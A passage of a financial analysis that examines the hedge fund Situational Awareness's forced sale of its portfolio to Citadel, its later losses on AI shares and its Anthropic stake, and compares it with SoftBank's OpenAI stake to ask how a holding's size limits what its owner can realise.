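Few rivals could bid for the portfolio, which at $16 billion was equal to almost a quarter of the money Citadel managed. An investor told Reuters that "there are only a few firms that could take down this much risk". The case supports the idea that very large investors have bargaining power in urgent deals, but here one large investor with cash took advantage of another without it.

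Citadel doesn't seem to have held the risk for long. PULSE's *Citadel offloads 80% of portfolio scooped up from Situational Awareness* collects headlines about the resale, but they don't give the prices or Citadel's method. If Citadel resold most of the shares without another large fall in price, the market could absorb them from a seller who had time, and the fund's problem was more the speed of the sale than the size of the position.

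SpotGamma attributes the rebound to relief that the fund had stopped selling. Shares that had little to do with the sale also rose, including the data-centre company TeraWulf, which gained 18.6%, while Nvidia gained only 1.9%. SpotGamma also cites the 28.3% rise in Cipher Mining, another data-centre company, which it says the fund never owned. But Goldman had listed Cipher among the fund's new or expanded positions in March. Some companies also reported good news that day, including record earnings at Bloom Energy, so the relief explanation is plausible but unproven.

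Situational Awareness couldn't have caused most of July's losses through its own sales. The Financial Times put the fall in AI shares at $3 trillion, according to a headline in PULSE's *Citadel’s swoop on Situational Awareness helped stem a $3tn AI rout* (2026). Gabaix and Koijen estimate that selling $1 of shares lowers the value of the whole market by $5. If the fund had sold $20 billion of shares, that would have lowered the market's value by $100 billion, or about 3% of the fall. Its sales could have had a much larger effect on smaller companies.

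Aschenbrenner partly blamed aggressive short-selling for the fund's losses, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after big losses* (2026). S3, a firm that tracks short positions, concluded that predatory short-sellers hadn't targeted the fund. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission demanded records of the fund's trading from several banks in August. Those records could show how much the fund's own sales moved prices.

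### After October

The fund soon returned to AI shares. At the end of September it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, a small Australian cloud company, which was over a quarter of its disclosed US holdings. AI shares fell again in October. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026), SharonAI's shares fell 58% that month and another 11% in November. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it kept all its shares, but if it did, it lost about $275 million, around 3% of the $10 billion it had after the July sale.

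Situational Awareness's stake in Anthropic, which it had kept out of the Citadel sale, got a market price when Anthropic listed in November. About 70% of the fund's portfolio was then in listed companies and 30% in private ones. The stake was probably worth more than in July, since SpotGamma reports that the fund bought it in the May funding round, when Anthropic's shares cost about 30% less than at the listing. Aschenbrenner has promised tighter limits on risk, but Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that he is considering trading with borrowed money again.

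### Why paper gains overstate what a large holder can keep

Investors normally value a holding at the latest price, which usually comes from trades in a tiny part of the company. Situational Awareness had to accept 10% less for its listed shares, after prices had already been falling for weeks, and its own sales may have contributed to that fall.

Private holdings have the same problem, and their prices are updated less often. SoftBank owns 13% of OpenAI, while Anthropic offered the public 8.4% of its shares when it listed. If OpenAI listed and sold a similar fraction, SoftBank would own more shares than all the buyers in the offering combined. Selling its stake at a 10% discount to the March valuation would reduce SoftBank's proceeds by about $11 billion, almost a quarter of its paper profit at that valuation.

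A long-term owner may never need to sell quickly, and so may avoid most of these costs, but debt can force a sale. SoftBank can wait as long as it can pay its interest and refinance its loans, and its Arm loan depends on Arm's share price, which can fall in a day. Before the last $30 billion for OpenAI, SoftBank's net debt was 17% of the value of its holdings, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That left much more room for losses than Situational Awareness had, though SoftBank has borrowed heavily since.

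### What would count against size as the explanation

Two cases can't establish a general rule, especially since SoftBank and Situational Awareness attracted attention because of their extreme gains and losses. Large investors with ordinary results are less likely to become case studies. Much of the evidence on the July sale also comes from people who spoke anonymously and may have had a stake in how others saw it.

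The best test of how much size contributed to Situational Awareness's loss would be to compare the fund with a small account that had the same holdings and borrowing. On the hypothetical balance sheet, the small account would have lost about 63%, compared with 69% for the fund, because it could have sold at the market price. If the shares would have fallen just as far without the fund's sales, size accounts for only about five or six percentage points of the loss. Much smaller funds have failed in similar ways, including Sowood Capital, which managed $3 billion when it sold a portfolio to Citadel in 2007.

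One could compare SoftBank's first Vision Fund with smaller investors who bought into the same companies in the same funding rounds. If those investors also trailed the index, high prices or poor choices would be a better explanation than the size of SoftBank's investments. But their results wouldn't rule out crowding, because SoftBank's money may have raised the prices that everyone paid.

The OpenAI stake could provide the strongest evidence against the idea that investing larger sums lowers returns. If SoftBank eventually sells the stake for about $111 billion, it will have made roughly $46 billion on $64.6 billion in a few years, before interest. That would be a higher percentage return than the first Vision Fund has earned in nine years, on a single investment about three-quarters as large as all of that fund's investments combined.
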